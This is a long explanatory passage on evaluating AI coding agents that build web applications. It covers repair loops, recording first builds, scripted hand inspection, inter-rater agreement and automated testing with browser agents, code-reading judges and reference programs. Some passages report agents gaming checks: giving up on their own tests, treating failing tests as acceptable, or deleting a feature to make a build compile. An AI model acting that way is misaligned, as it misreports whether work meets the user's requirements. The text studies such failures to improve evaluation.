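The third rule in the table makes testing part of the build. In Liang and colleagues' set-up, a browser agent tries every acceptance test on the running application. For each failure, the coding agent receives a report of which steps worked, where the test failed and what the page displayed at that point. It then makes repairs, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agent reaches the cap. With sufficiently capable models, this raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. A weaker model benefited only after the researchers replaced its unreliable feedback with feedback from a stronger tester.

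The gains are large enough to matter, but they come from the agent and the tester together. For a fair comparison, two agents need the same tester and the same cap, and the evaluator should record how many rounds each one used. Liang and colleagues' pass criterion, which lets the cycle end when every test passes at least partially, is reasonable in an experiment on repair but too lenient for someone who wants all eight notes requirements met in full.

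Repairs can also cause regressions, which Liang and colleagues found to be a particular risk when the agent repaired the whole project at once. In another version of their method, the agent builds one feature at a time, and after each change the system reruns all the tests that passed earlier. This catches a regression while its cause is still easy to find, but it requires more testing.

A time limit can penalise a model for slow servers or for reasoning at length. Vibe Code Bench originally stopped a model after five hours or 1,000 turns. Krishnan had favoured counting turns, which avoids both problems, but the team settled on time alone because some agent products don't show how many turns they take. (Vals AI's current description of the method still includes both limits.) A time limit also allows comparisons with human developers, which a turn limit would not.

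At first, the time limit produced some misleading zeros. Some agents were still adding features when the five hours ended and had not yet packaged the application so that it could start, so they scored zero despite hours of work. The team added a warning 30 minutes before the end, which seems fair, since a developer with a deadline can check the time. GPT-5 sometimes used up its whole window waiting for a command that follows a log file forever, or for a tool on which it had set an extremely long timeout. Limiting the time for each command as well as for the whole run would prevent most of these failures.

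The five-hour limit is now so long that it rarely affects the result. On the leaderboard of 3 December 2026, none of the 53 models averaged more than 1 hour 36 minutes per application. Most builds presumably end because the agent says it is done. A much shorter limit might change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 83.5% and took about 41 minutes on average, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 76.2% in about 14 minutes, so Gemini 4 Hydrogen might well come out ahead under a 20-minute limit.

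For most comparisons, it is probably best to let the agent decide when it is done, within a generous time limit and with a warning before time runs out. The evaluator can then apply the compile-and-serve rule as a check before further testing. If the evaluation measures how well an agent responds to correction, repair rounds should start only after that check.

### Recording the first build before any repair

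Evaluators should keep a separate record of the version an agent hands over before anyone reports a fault, because that version shows what a user would get from a single request. Once repairs begin, the result also depends on how much help the evaluator gives.

*OpenHarmony Bench* records whether a project builds separately from whether the app passes functional tests. Its 153 tasks ask agents to add features to existing apps or fix bugs in them. These tasks are smaller than whole-application builds, but the same procedure would work equally well for both. When the agent finishes, the system builds the project and records the result. If the build fails, the agent gets up to five rounds to repair it, using only the compiler's messages and logs. The agent never sees the functional tests. The system then builds the project again, installs the app on a simulated phone and runs those tests.

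The agents could run builds themselves while they worked, but many still handed over projects that did not compile. Averaged over three runs, the first build succeeded for 59.3% to 87.6% of tasks, depending on the model. After the repairs, the range was 94.8% to 100%, yet the models completed only 48.4% to 58.4% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows this gap most clearly. Its first build succeeded for 64.7% of tasks and its builds all succeeded after repair, but it completed only 52.1% of the tasks.

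The eight models were almost equal on final builds, so recording only those would have hidden differences in their first builds. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 ended with nearly the same share of successful builds (98.0% and 98.9%) and of completed tasks (58.4% and 57.3%), but about a third of GLM-5.2's first builds had failed, compared with an eighth of Kimi-K3's. Someone without an automatic repair system would have noticed that difference. First builds alone would also have been misleading, because GLM-5.2 ranked only fifth on them but completed the most tasks.

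The build check alone can't show that an agent completed a task. Each of the benchmark's 153 tasks starts from a project that already runs but fails every functional test until someone makes the requested change. An agent that changed nothing would therefore pass every build check without completing any task.

Repairing a build can also reveal good work that a blocking error would hide. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, asked three older models to write a Python program that works out a family tree of species from their DNA. Each model made three attempts, following the same 14 prompts, and could not run its own code. Only two of the nine programs ran as delivered, both by GPT-4.1. The other seven each had one to five errors, such as a missing import or a variable whose name changed halfway through.

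A developer corrected these by hand to remove errors that stopped the program, but could not fix mistakes in its logic unless the error message made the solution obvious. Szych and Schwerk then ran seven tests on every program. The two that had needed no corrections passed four and three. The best result, five, came from a DeepSeek program that had needed four corrections, while one of the Claude Opus 4 programs passed none even after repair. The compile-and-serve rule can therefore reject the best program in a group, though nine programs and one task are not enough to establish how often this happens.

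Evaluators need a strict rule for which repairs a developer may make, because a developer who also fixed the logic would be testing their own program instead of the agent's. Even with such a rule, two people might disagree about which fixes an error message makes obvious, so an evaluator should list every change. Automatic repair by the agent, as in OpenHarmony Bench, avoids this disagreement and is easier to repeat exactly.

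How much an agent may change in each round also affects the outcome. Li and colleagues trained a small controller that decides, after each compile error, whether the model should edit one small area of the project or several connected files. Their full method raised the share of GPT-4o's Angular projects that compiled and ran from 71.1% to 89.2%. Not all of this gain came from repair, because the method also divides each page into smaller pieces before the model writes any code.

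The study examined the repairs more directly in difficult projects where small edits had stopped helping. When the model could make only small edits, 21.7% of these projects compiled and ran. When it always made broad edits, 44.8% did. That share was not higher partly because the broad edits disturbed files that had been fine. Choosing between the two kinds of edit raised the share to 76.2%. The study measured whether projects compiled and ran and how closely the page resembled the screenshot, but not whether the buttons worked.

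That omission matters because the easiest way to clear an error is sometimes to remove the feature that causes it. Suppose the sharing dialog in the notes application refers to a missing file. The agent could write the file or delete the dialog. Either change makes the project compile, but if the agent deletes the dialog, Ana can no longer share a note. In that case, neither the first build nor the repaired one meets R7, and a record containing only "fixed in round one" would not show why.

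The evaluator should therefore keep a complete copy of the first build and of the project after each round of corrections, and run the functional checks on every copy that starts. *TeleGen* (2026) gives a model records of what happened inside the running application to help it make repairs. For one of its two benchmarks, it similarly reports the share of tasks that passed on the first attempt and the share that passed within two. The records affect only the second attempt, so the first-attempt figure is the same with and without them, and any difference in the two-attempt figure comes from the repair.

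## Inspecting the application by hand

Once the build is running, the most direct way to check whether it meets its requirements is for a person to test them by hand. An inspector needs no test code, can cope with any layout, and may notice faults that nobody thought to list. But two people who click around freely will test different things, and neither could repeat their own session exactly. Having inspectors follow a written script largely fixes both problems.

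### A script for the notes application

The script breaks each acceptance criterion into lines with one action and one expected result. For creating a note (R2), deleting one (R4) and keeping notes through a restart (R6), the lines might be:

| Line | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana writes the note "buy milk 4127" | The note appears |
| 2 | Ana writes the note "train at nine 4127" | The note appears |
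| 3 | Ana reloads the page | Both notes are there |
| 4 | Ana deletes "buy milk 4127" | The note disappears |
| 5 | Ana reloads the page | Only "train at nine 4127" remains |
| 6 | The inspector stops the application and starts it again | The login page loads |
| 7 | Ana logs in from a different browser | "train at nine 4127" is there and "buy milk 4127" is not |

A failure on line 3 points to saving, and a failure on line 5 points to deletion. If one line said "Ana creates two notes, deletes one and reloads", a failure would not show which of the two was at fault. The number, 4127 here, changes with every session so that the inspector can't mistake a sample note that came with the build for one Ana has just written.

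The inspection then goes as follows:

1. Start from an untouched copy of the build with an empty database, and create new accounts. A sign-up form that works properly may refuse an email address left over from an earlier session.
2. Follow the script in order and record a verdict for each line before moving to the next: pass, fail, or "could not test" with the reason.
3. If a feature seems to be missing, look through every page and menu for two minutes before failing the line. If something else goes wrong, try it once more with new data.
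4. For each failure, save a screenshot, the page's address and the text of the browser console.
5. Have a second inspector do the same on a separate copy, without seeing the first inspector's verdicts.
6. Compare the two sets of verdicts and settle the differences by a rule chosen in advance. Keep the original verdicts too.

The restart should stop the server and the database but keep the stored data. For an application that runs in Docker containers, `docker compose stop` and `docker compose start` do this. `docker compose down -v` deletes the data, which would make almost any build fail. Ana changes browsers because some applications keep notes in the browser's storage. Her first browser would still have those notes after the restart, even if the server had never saved them.

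Inspectors also need a written definition of a pass. In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web applications from vague requests, human inspectors pass a criterion if the feature is present, using it has the described effect, and the application saves and displays any data correctly. Inspectors judge each criterion separately, apply only its literal text, ignore cosmetic differences and leave nothing blank.

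The ban on blanks is the most debatable of these conventions. In *OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people who played browser games built by agents could not decide whether the game met 66 of 307 requirements (21.5%). The share was 28.0% for requirements that the agents had not seen, which cover matters such as edge cases and interactions between systems. The play-testing protocol lasted 12 minutes, and a player may never reach the situation that a requirement describes. If forced to choose, the players would have guessed in those 66 cases. "Could not test" is also the right verdict when an earlier fault blocks a line. If nobody can sign up, for example, the inspector has found only one fault, even if it blocks several other lines.

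Saved evidence can let someone else review a verdict later, but it isn't always enough. In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), engineers reviewed 300 browser tests using screenshots and a record of the actions. They could judge 261 tests this way but had to open the application for the other 39 (13%). They agreed with the benchmark's automated verdict on 95.0% of the tests they could judge from the saved evidence, but on only 38.5% of the rest. Evaluators should therefore keep the build until the verdicts are final. A recording of the whole session is also worth having, because reviewers can't detect a false pass from screenshots of failures.

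A short trial helps check whether inspectors understand the rules. *WebTestBench* (2026), which measures how well agents test AI-generated web applications, had candidates study its guidelines and annotate three samples, then kept only those who were accurate and consistent. A senior reviewer resolved later disagreements.

Other rules for settling disagreements also work. *UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recreating applications from screenshots, and two people rated each type of interaction as working, partly working or failed. Ratings one step apart were averaged, and a third person decided when one inspector said "working" and the other "failed". For a pass-or-fail script, where an average would mean little, the two inspectors could together repeat the disputed line with new data and call in a third person only if they still disagree. The evaluator should choose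 the rule before the first inspection, because a choice made afterwards could favour one agent.

### Three tools, five applications and an inspector

Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026), in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, used a similar protocol on 48 projects. They compared three agentic IDEs (code editors with a built-in coding agent): GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf. Each tool built five applications three times: a note manager, a login module, a file-hosting service, a real-time chat, and a task queue that runs jobs in the background. These 45 projects all used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a long-superseded model. The other three rebuilt the note manager with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The specifications described the functions in general terms but fixed the server's addresses, the data fields and the programming tools, and required the agent to write automated tests.

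Every project went through six validation steps:

1. *Installation.* Install and launch the application from the files and instructions that the agent delivered.
2. *Acceptance tests.* Try the features by hand in a browser, since each build looks different.
3. *Server tests.* Run prepared scripts that check the server's replies, its handling of errors and the resulting changes to the data.
4. *Persistence.* Create or change some data, restart the application and look for the data again.
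5. *The agent's own tests.* Run them and measure how much of the server code they execute.
6. *Project structure.* Check that the files are in the required folders.

If any step revealed an error, the agent received a corrective prompt with a list of what the inspector had observed and what should have happened, and an instruction to change nothing else. The inspector then repeated all six steps. This could continue for up to ten rounds.

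The results for the 45 projects built with Claude Sonnet 3.5 were:

| | Copilot | Cursor | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per project | 1.67 | 2.87 | 1.93 |
| Errors in the agent's own tests, per project | 0.73 | 1.53 | 0.93 |
| Corrective iterations per project | 1.13 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| Regressions in all 15 projects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent's working time per project | 9 min 43 s | 6 min 33 s | 14 min 7 s |
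| Manual verification time per project | 12 min 22 s | 11 min 40 s | 12 min 24 s |

Almost half of the errors (49.6%) were in the tests that the agents wrote. Some agents gave up on the tests after a few failed attempts, and some treated failing tests as acceptable. These errors violate the specification, which asked for tests, but they are weak evidence of whether the application works. Without them, the averages fall to about 0.9 errors for Copilot, 1.3 for Cursor and 1.0 for Windsurf, and much of Cursor's apparent disadvantage disappears. Evaluators who use this protocol should report test errors separately from other errors.

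Marceca and colleagues conclude that complex and less common architectures cause more errors. Their figures only partly support this. The task queue averaged 3.1 errors across the three tools, but the real-time chat averaged 1.0, the fewest, and the simple note manager averaged 4.0, the most. Timing may explain the note manager's poor result, since its first builds date from April 2025 and the tools kept changing while the experiments continued until January 2026.

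The paper describes regressions as rare, which seems to understate their frequency. The averages imply about 68 corrective rounds, so the 12 regressions amount to roughly one for every six rounds. Eight of them occurred in the note manager, over about 25 rounds. An inspector who rechecked only the reported errors would probably have missed most of them.

All the projects met their requirements before the tenth round, but the agents had the inspector's help, so this is not a 100% success rate for the agents alone. The inspector could forward an error message if the application produced one, but if a button did nothing, the inspector had to gather information, such as server errors, before writing a useful prompt. The paper gives the average number of rounds but not the share of first builds that passed all six steps.

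"Converged" also means only that the six steps found nothing more. Marceca and colleagues scanned the finished server code with SonarQube, a program that looks for likely faults without running the code. In the task queues, it reported an average of 9 reliability issues per project for Copilot, 11.7 for Cursor and 4.3 for Windsurf. Such scanners raise false alarms, so some of these issues would not have affected a user, but others may be faults that the inspection missed.

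The repeat builds show how quickly scores of this kind go out of date. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and newer versions of the tools, errors in the note manager fell from 2.00 to zero for Copilot, from 6.33 to 2.00 for Cursor and from 3.67 to zero for Windsurf, with no regressions. (The paper counts three repeat builds in total, but Cursor's average of 0.33 corrective rounds suggests three per tool.) Sonnet 4.5 has since been superseded, but the protocol would work just as well on an application built today.

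Manual verification of the note manager also fell from between 14 and 19 minutes to between 4 and 6. Nearly all of the saving seems to have come from needing fewer rounds. If the logged times cover every round, each inspection averaged 3.6 to 5.2 minutes for the early builds and 3.9 to 4.5 minutes for the later ones. Better agents therefore make hand inspection faster overall, at least when the inspector keeps checking a build until it passes.

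### How often two inspectors agree

Marceca and colleagues do not report how many people inspected each project or how often their verdicts matched. Tran and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers for Vibe Code Bench, using 18 applications with 1,401 substeps in total. Two of three reviewers tested each application, performing every substep in a browser and marking it pass or fail. They could not see the code or the browser console. The three pairs of reviewers agreed on 88.6%, 91.4% and 93.6% of the substeps they had both judged.

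Two inspectors can reach agreement figures this high without agreeing about the faults. Suppose two people each check the same 100 lines and each pass 90.

| | Second inspector passes | Second inspector fails |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector passes | 85 | 5 |
| First inspector fails | 5 | 5 |

The two inspectors agree on 90 lines out of 100. But of the 15 lines that at least one of them failed, they both failed only five. If a developer asked each inspector for a list of faults, the lists would be half different.

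Much of their agreement could have come about by chance. If each inspector passed 90% of the lines at random, both would pass a given line with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would therefore agree on 82% of lines without looking at the application. Cohen's kappa, which *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses to compare people's grades of coding agents' work, corrects for this:

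κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two inspectors achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The same 90% agreement can give a much higher kappa when passes and failures are evenly balanced. In an audit for *TeleGen*, one person judged 60 tasks, deliberately split between 30 that a browser agent had passed and 30 that it had failed. The person agreed with the agent on 90.0% of the tasks, and kappa was 0.80.

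Tran and colleagues report only raw agreement. Their three percentages would correspond to kappas between 0.37 and 0.64 if the reviewers had passed 90% of substeps, and between 0.77 and 0.87 if they had passed half. The higher range is probably closer to the truth. Many substeps must have failed, since the three models that built these applications passed only 32% to 54% of their workflows across the whole test set.

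Agreement between raters in other hand inspections is also fairly good after correcting for chance. Chen, Guo and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can also account for how far apart two ratings are. Alpha was 0.77 for whether an application had a given type of interaction and 0.72 for whether that interaction worked.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item gets the same verdict. *SpecEval* (2025), which asked people whether chatbots' answers followed written rules, found low kappas and attributed them to most answers complying. Suppose two inspectors each fail two lines out of 100, with one failure in common. They agree on 98 lines, yet kappa is only 0.49. This will happen more often as agents improve and more lines pass. It is safest to publish the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate either measure.

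Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the inspectors were right, since both might overlook the same feature. Krishnan reports that the automated tester for Vibe Code Bench was often more persistent than people in looking for a feature, and correctly passed some that people had failed. The two-minute search in the protocol above should prevent some of these false fails. If Ana still can't find the sharing option after two minutes, the application may technically meet the requirement with an option that is hard to find. A pass alone would conceal that difficulty, but the evaluator can record it in a note beside the verdict.

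### What people catch, and what it costs

AfterQuery's *App-Bench*, published in December 2025, based all its scores on hand inspection. It gave ten tools the same six tasks, including a financial dashboard, a pharmacy system and a hospital management system. Five of the tools were website builders for people who don't program, and five were coding assistants. Each specification listed 20 to 40 numbered requirements, each worth one point.

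In AfterQuery's evaluation, two experienced developers graded every application independently. They tried each feature, checked that the database kept the data, and tested features that involved several users. They gave no partial credit and considered appearance only if it stopped a feature from working. When they disagreed, they tested the feature again together and agreed on a result. AfterQuery did not publish how often that happened. Each tool had three attempts at each task and only the best score counted, so the results are higher than a user would typically get from one request. Orchids, a website builder, scored highest at 76.8%. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 scored 67.5%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero. These models have since been superseded.

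The graders' notes describe faults that a person would notice within seconds. One application had separate home pages for two kinds of user and switched between them every half second. In another, an element covered almost the whole interface. In a drawing tool, the lines appeared some distance from the cursor. A script that looks for a button in the page's code, or sends its clicks straight to that button, might well miss these faults. The notes are also a reason to keep the restart in the protocol. Marceca and colleagues found no persistence errors in their 45 projects, but one of the website builders in App-Bench repeatedly failed to store user accounts in a database, although the requirements called for it.

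People can also be too lenient. Of the 241 requirements that the players in OCTAVE could judge, they passed 75.9%, while a model that read the games' source code passed only 46.9%. The players may still have been right, because the model never ran the games and gave credit only when it found every part of a requirement in the code. But someone who sees an enemy chasing the player may easily pass a requirement about how the enemy chooses its route. A polished appearance may also make people lenient. Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), who compared three services that turn prompts into applications, observe that visual polish, correct function and users' trust often don't go together. Exact expected results, such as "only 'train at nine 4127' remains", help with both problems because they leave little room for a generous impression.

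Fatigue is harder to control. The three reviewers for Vibe Code Bench recorded about 2,800 verdicts, or more than 900 each. App-Bench had 180 attempts, two graders and at least 20 requirements per application, so a full inspection would have taken at least 7,200 verdicts, although the graders could presumably skip applications that never started. In work like this, someone's attention very likely lapses. Short sessions should help. An evaluator can also secretly include a build with a known fault, such as a delete button that only hides the note until the next reload, and see whether the inspectors catch it.

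Inspection by hand costs little for a small study. Marceca and colleagues spent about 12 minutes on each project, which would cost about $12 at $60 an hour, or $24 with a second inspector. In November 2025, Krishnan put the cost of automated testing for Vibe Code Bench at $10–20 per application, so automation was not obviously cheaper, although those tests were probably longer.

Inspecting by hand is harder to justify when an evaluator wants to test many agents or repeat the tests for each new model. The test set of Vibe Code Bench contains 5,136 substeps. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 43 hours to inspect a single model's applications once, and a second inspector would double that. Krishnan ruled out human evaluation as too slow and expensive for measuring models consistently. Someone choosing between three agents for one application can reasonably have two people inspect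 every build. An evaluator who adds new models to a benchmark every month will have to automate most of the checks, but can have people inspect a sample to find out how far to trust the automated verdicts.

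## Automating the functional checks

Evaluators automate the functional checks by four methods. Each looks at something different, so each tends to make different mistakes.

| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | A program sends fixed requests or clicks and compares the results with fixed expectations | The expectation is so weak that a broken feature meets it | The application uses a label or address that the script doesn't know |
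| Browser agent | A model operates the application, following written steps, and judges what it sees | The screen looks right, but the server saved nothing | The agent can't work a date picker and blames the application |
| Code-reading judge | A model compares the source code with a list of requirements | The code looks right but fails when it runs | The judge overlooks a feature in long or unusual code |
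| Reference program | A script compares the new program's output with that of an existing program | No test uses the input on which the two differ | The outputs differ in some harmless way, such as an extra space |

### Scripted tests

A scripted test uses the application in a fixed way. It can send requests straight to the server, as BackendForge's tests do, or control a browser through a library such as Playwright. For the search requirement in the notes application (R5), once Ana has logged in and written her two notes, a Playwright script might contain these lines:

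```
await page.getByLabel('Search').fill('milk');
await expect(page.getByText('buy milk')).toBeVisible();
await expect(page.getByText('train at nine')).toBeHidden();
```

The first line types "milk" into the field labelled "Search". The other two wait up to five seconds for one note to be visible and the other to be gone. On a working build, the check takes about a second and costs almost no money to repeat.

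The script can easily fail a good build. If the field's label is "Find a note", the first line finds nothing and times out. If the page shows the open note beside the list, the second line finds "buy milk" twice and stops with an error. The script can also pass a bad build. If the search field does nothing but the home page shows only the newest note, which happens to be "buy milk", all three lines succeed. Searching for "train" as well would expose the fault.

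In Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues avoided scripts that depend on fixed page elements because of false fails of this kind. Scripts work better when the agent doesn't choose the design. In VISTA, where agents build from detailed mock-ups, Guo, Li and colleagues had people annotate 8,487 components with their position, the kind of interaction each allows and the page each should lead to. The evaluator then looks for every component in the running application and tries it.

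Another solution is to write the script after the application is built. Krishnan describes how the Vibe Code Bench team gave a language model the submitted code and a plain-language description of the desired functions, and had it generate tests for that application. The team tried unit tests, Playwright scripts and instructions for a browser agent, and found that the browser agent alone was enough. With access to the code, the model can use the application's own labels in the tests, such as the name of the search field. But it may also take the expected results from the code, and then the tests will pass even if the application behaves incorrectly.

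### A browser agent that follows written steps

The evaluator in Vibe Code Bench starts from the same workflows that a human tester could use. It works through them as follows:

1. *Start the application.* The evaluator runs the start command and waits for the address to respond.
2. *Open a fresh browser.* Each workflow gets a new browser session, with nothing left over from earlier ones, and its own user names, such as `zeeter_3`.
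3. *Act.* A program called Browser Use shows the page to a language model, which chooses an action such as clicking a button or filling in a field. Browser Use carries out the action and shows the model the result. This can continue for up to 100 rounds per workflow.
4. *Judge each substep.* The model returns a pass or a fail for every substep. If it returns no verdicts, for example because it ran out of time, the workflow fails.
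5. *Save the evidence.* The evaluator keeps screenshots, the state of the page and a record of the agent's actions.

The agent can handle a search field called "Find a note" because it reads the page much as a person would. Its false fails have other causes, and several changes that Vals AI made in February 2026 suggest what they are. The company gave the agent tools for awkward page elements such as date pickers, improved its ability to wait for an action to finish, and supplied sample files for it to upload. Without those files, an agent could mark a working upload form as failed because it had nothing to upload.

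The written steps can also contain errors. One of the published workflows for Zeeter, the short-message network, has the agent create a member, `zeeter_7_a`, sign out, create `zeeter_7_b` and like a post. The next step is to sign out from `zeeter_7_a`, which is no longer signed in. Most people would sign out of whichever account was open and carry on, but an agent that follows the instructions literally might fail the step.

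False passes are most likely when the fault isn't visible on the screen. Each Zeeter workflow takes place in a single browser, even when it involves two members. An application that kept all its accounts and posts in that browser's storage could therefore pass all ten published workflows, although two people on different computers would never see each other's posts. The instructions require coding agents to use a proper database, but none of these workflows would detect that an agent hadn't. The hand inspection of the notes application catches this fault by having Ana log in from a different browser.

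### How often browser agents agree with people

Tran and colleagues tested four models as evaluators on the 18 applications and 1,401 substeps that their human reviewers had judged.

| Model operating the browser | Average agreement with the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

The first three come close to the reviewers' agreement with each other, which was 88.6% to 93.6%. GPT-5.2 agreed with the reviewers less often than a coin flip would, which is about half the time. Tran and colleagues don't explain why. GPT-5.2 may have marked nearly every substep as failed, which would limit its agreement mostly to the substeps that the reviewers had also failed. Perhaps it had trouble using Browser Use or returning its verdicts in the required form. GPT-5.2 was among the four best builders on the same benchmark,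 so skill at building applications is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can test them, at least with a given set of tools.

All four models are now out of date, but the result still matters. A benchmark that happened to choose GPT-5.2 as its evaluator would have published mostly wrong scores, and no one could have told from the scores alone.

Running the evaluator again doesn't reveal this kind of error, because an evaluator that misses the same menu every time still gives consistent scores. Tran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 test the same 18 builds five times each. The average scores for the three models that had built them had standard errors of only 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points, which suggests that chance had little effect on the averages.

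*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher agreement figure, with its evaluator matching human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. Replit, whose product builds applications from prompts, developed the benchmark with the investment firm Georgian. The test plans describe what a user would do, such as booking an appointment or playing a round of the party game Mafia (Vaezipoor, *Vibe Check*). To carry out a plan, the evaluator writes a few lines of browser-control code, runs them, looks at the result and writes the next few. This combines a script's precise clicks with an agent's ability to adapt to an unfamiliar page.

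This evaluator was tested on different applications and steps from the one in Vibe Code Bench, so the results don't show that it makes about a fourteenth as many errors. ViBench's steps were probably easier to judge, since 99% is well above the agreement between Tran and colleagues' human reviewers. Replit also has a commercial interest in the benchmark, which it runs about ten times a week on its own product, and Georgian is an investor in Replit.

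An agreement figure also doesn't show whether the evaluator errs towards passing or failing. Liang and colleagues measured these two kinds of error separately for the testing agent they used to guide repairs. They wrote ten very small applications, including a to-do list, a calculator and a login page, and made a broken copy of each with one visible defect. The broken calculator, for example, subtracts when it should add. The agent ran two tests on each of the 20 applications.

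| | Verdicts | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken applications | 20 | 20 | 0 false passes |
| Working applications | 20 | 15 | 5 false fails |

Liang and colleagues call the incorrect failure verdicts "false positives". The five wrong verdicts may involve fewer than five applications, since each application was tested twice. Three came from the browser-control code that the agent wrote. For example, the agent was told to click a calculator's add button and looked for the text "Add", but the button showed "+". In the other two cases, the agent was too strict. It rejected one registration form because the confirmation message was worded differently from the test.

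Liang and colleagues consider false fails preferable to false passes in a repair loop, because a false fail causes an unnecessary repair while a false pass leaves a defect in place. They also say the agent catches all real defects, but 20 verdicts are too few to support that claim. A tester that missed one defect in seven would still get 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty, and these defects were easy to see. The agent also reads a structured text description of the page rather than an image, so the description might well look normal even if a drawing tool put its lines in the wrong place.

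False fails became a serious problem when a weaker model did the testing. Qwen3.5 would identify a button, write faulty code to click it, and then report that the application had failed. In one case the same mistake used up all five repair rounds. Overall, 56.2% of Qwen3.5's tests ended in failure, compared with 21.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested applications written by the same Qwen3.5 model. Part of the difference will reflect the quality of the applications, because better feedback also produced better ones.

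### A second judge for the failures

False fails matter more as coding agents improve. Suppose an evaluator catches every fault but wrongly fails 5% of the substeps that work. When half of an agent's substeps work, about one in 20 of the reported failures is the evaluator's mistake, but when 95% work, about half are.

Version 1.1.1 of Vibe Code Bench, which Vals AI released on 23 November 2026, addresses this with a second judge model. Whenever the browser agent marks a check as failed, the second judge reviews the saved screenshots, the state of the page and the agent's actions, and the failure counts only if this evidence supports it. For example, the second judge can discard a failure if the record shows that the agent clicked beside the "Save" button and then reported that saving doesn't work. The same release requires every substep of a workflow to pass, so one uncorrected false failure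 would now cause the whole workflow to fail.

The second judge reviews only the checks that the browser agent marked as failed, so it can't correct false passes. It can also add new ones by overturning a real failure. Suppose an application has 1,000 substeps, of which 800 work. The browser agent wrongly fails 80 of these and wrongly passes 20 of the 200 that don't work. The second judge reviews all 260 failures. It overturns 60 of the 80 false failures, but also 9 of the 180 real ones.

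| | Browser agent alone | With the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| False fails | 80 | 20 |
| False passes | 20 | 29 |

Half of the errors have gone, which is a clear improvement, but the remaining ones now favour the application.

Missing features are probably the hardest cases for the second judge. If the browser agent reports that it found no way to share a note, the screenshots show only the pages it visited, so the judge has to decide whether a search of four pages is enough evidence that the feature doesn't exist. Reviewing a random sample of the passes, with the same judge or by hand, would at least show how common false passes are.

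Testing has also become much cheaper. In November 2025, Krishnan put the cost at $10–20 per application, often more than the application had cost to build; GPT-5's builds averaged $1.53. Vals AI now reports a testing cost of about $2, after a reduction of 85–90%, so testing one model's 50 applications costs about $100 instead of $500–1,000. Vals AI attributes the saving to all of its changes together, including a newer and faster model for the browser agent. Most of the saving presumably comes from that model, since a second judge only adds work.

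The 86.4% agreement with people applies to the old combination of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier Browser Use. The release notes give no equivalent figure for the new evaluator, so it needs its own comparison. Vals AI regraded existing builds, so the changes in score come only from the grading. They don't show how much the second judge contributed, because the stricter pass rule took effect at the same time and lowered all the scores.

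### Judging from the code alone

A model can also read the code and judge whether it contains what the user asked for, without starting the application. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 1,572 requests that people had typed into an online AI service. One request is for a Pomodoro timer, which divides work into timed sessions, with a minimalist design and a sound when time is up. Three language models proposed checklists for each request, and human experts merged and checked them. The functional checklist for the timer has five items: set the duration, start, pause, reset, and play a sound at the end.

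The judge, GPT-5-chat, receives only the code and the checklist and scores how well they match. It doesn't load the page, although other measures in the benchmark do, for example to collect console errors. For the timer, the judge can confirm that the code contains a reset function and a command to play a sound, but not that the sound file exists at the address in the code. It might also miss that the timer runs slow, because the code looks sensible. Browsers run code less often in a tab that the user isn't looking at, so a timer that subtracts one second at every tick can fall minutes behind while the user works in another window.

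A judge that read only the page's code would also have passed the notes application that couldn't save a note, because the fault was in the database's permission rules.

False fails happen when the judge doesn't find or recognise the code for a feature. They should be less common in WebCoderBench than elsewhere, because its applications are plain web pages without a server and have relatively little code to search. In a larger project, a feature may depend on a dozen files and an outside library. This may partly explain why the model that read the games' code in OCTAVE passed so many fewer requirements than the players did.

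Liu, Fu and colleagues tested whether their judge was stable by running each of its measures three times on 50 requests. The scores varied significantly less between repeats than between the models under test. As with browser agents, this consistency doesn't show that the judge's scores are correct.

Reading the code is still a useful supplement because it can reveal things that a browser session can't, such as whether the server stores passwords unencrypted or has code to send a reminder due in 30 days. It also takes little effort and can point a tester to suspicious places. But a feature has to work in the running application, so a pass based on the code alone should count as a prediction that someone still has to test.

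### Comparing with a reference program

When an agent rebuilds existing software, the evaluator can run the original program to get the correct output. The benchmarks MirrorCode and ProgramBench do this with command-line programs, which take typed commands and usually reply with text. MirrorCode is by the research group Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, and ProgramBench is by a team mostly at Meta.

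| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs to rebuild | 25 | 200 |
| What the agent receives | The original program, its documentation and about two-thirds of the tests | The original program and its documentation |
| What the tests compare | All normal and error output, which must match exactly | Output, exit codes (numbers that signal success or failure) and changes to files |
| When a task counts as solved | All tests pass, including the hidden ones | All tests pass, and all of them are hidden |

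In both cases the agent can run the original as often as it likes but can't read its code or access the internet. ProgramBench's instructions, reprinted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), tell the agent to work out the program's behaviour only by using it and reading the documentation. If the documentation says that a command sorts its results but not how it handles ties, the agent can sort two equal items to find out. *HarnessPro* (2026), which develops harnesses for coding agents, builds this into a routine in which the agent probes the original, checks its own version against it, and reserves time for a clean rebuild at the end.

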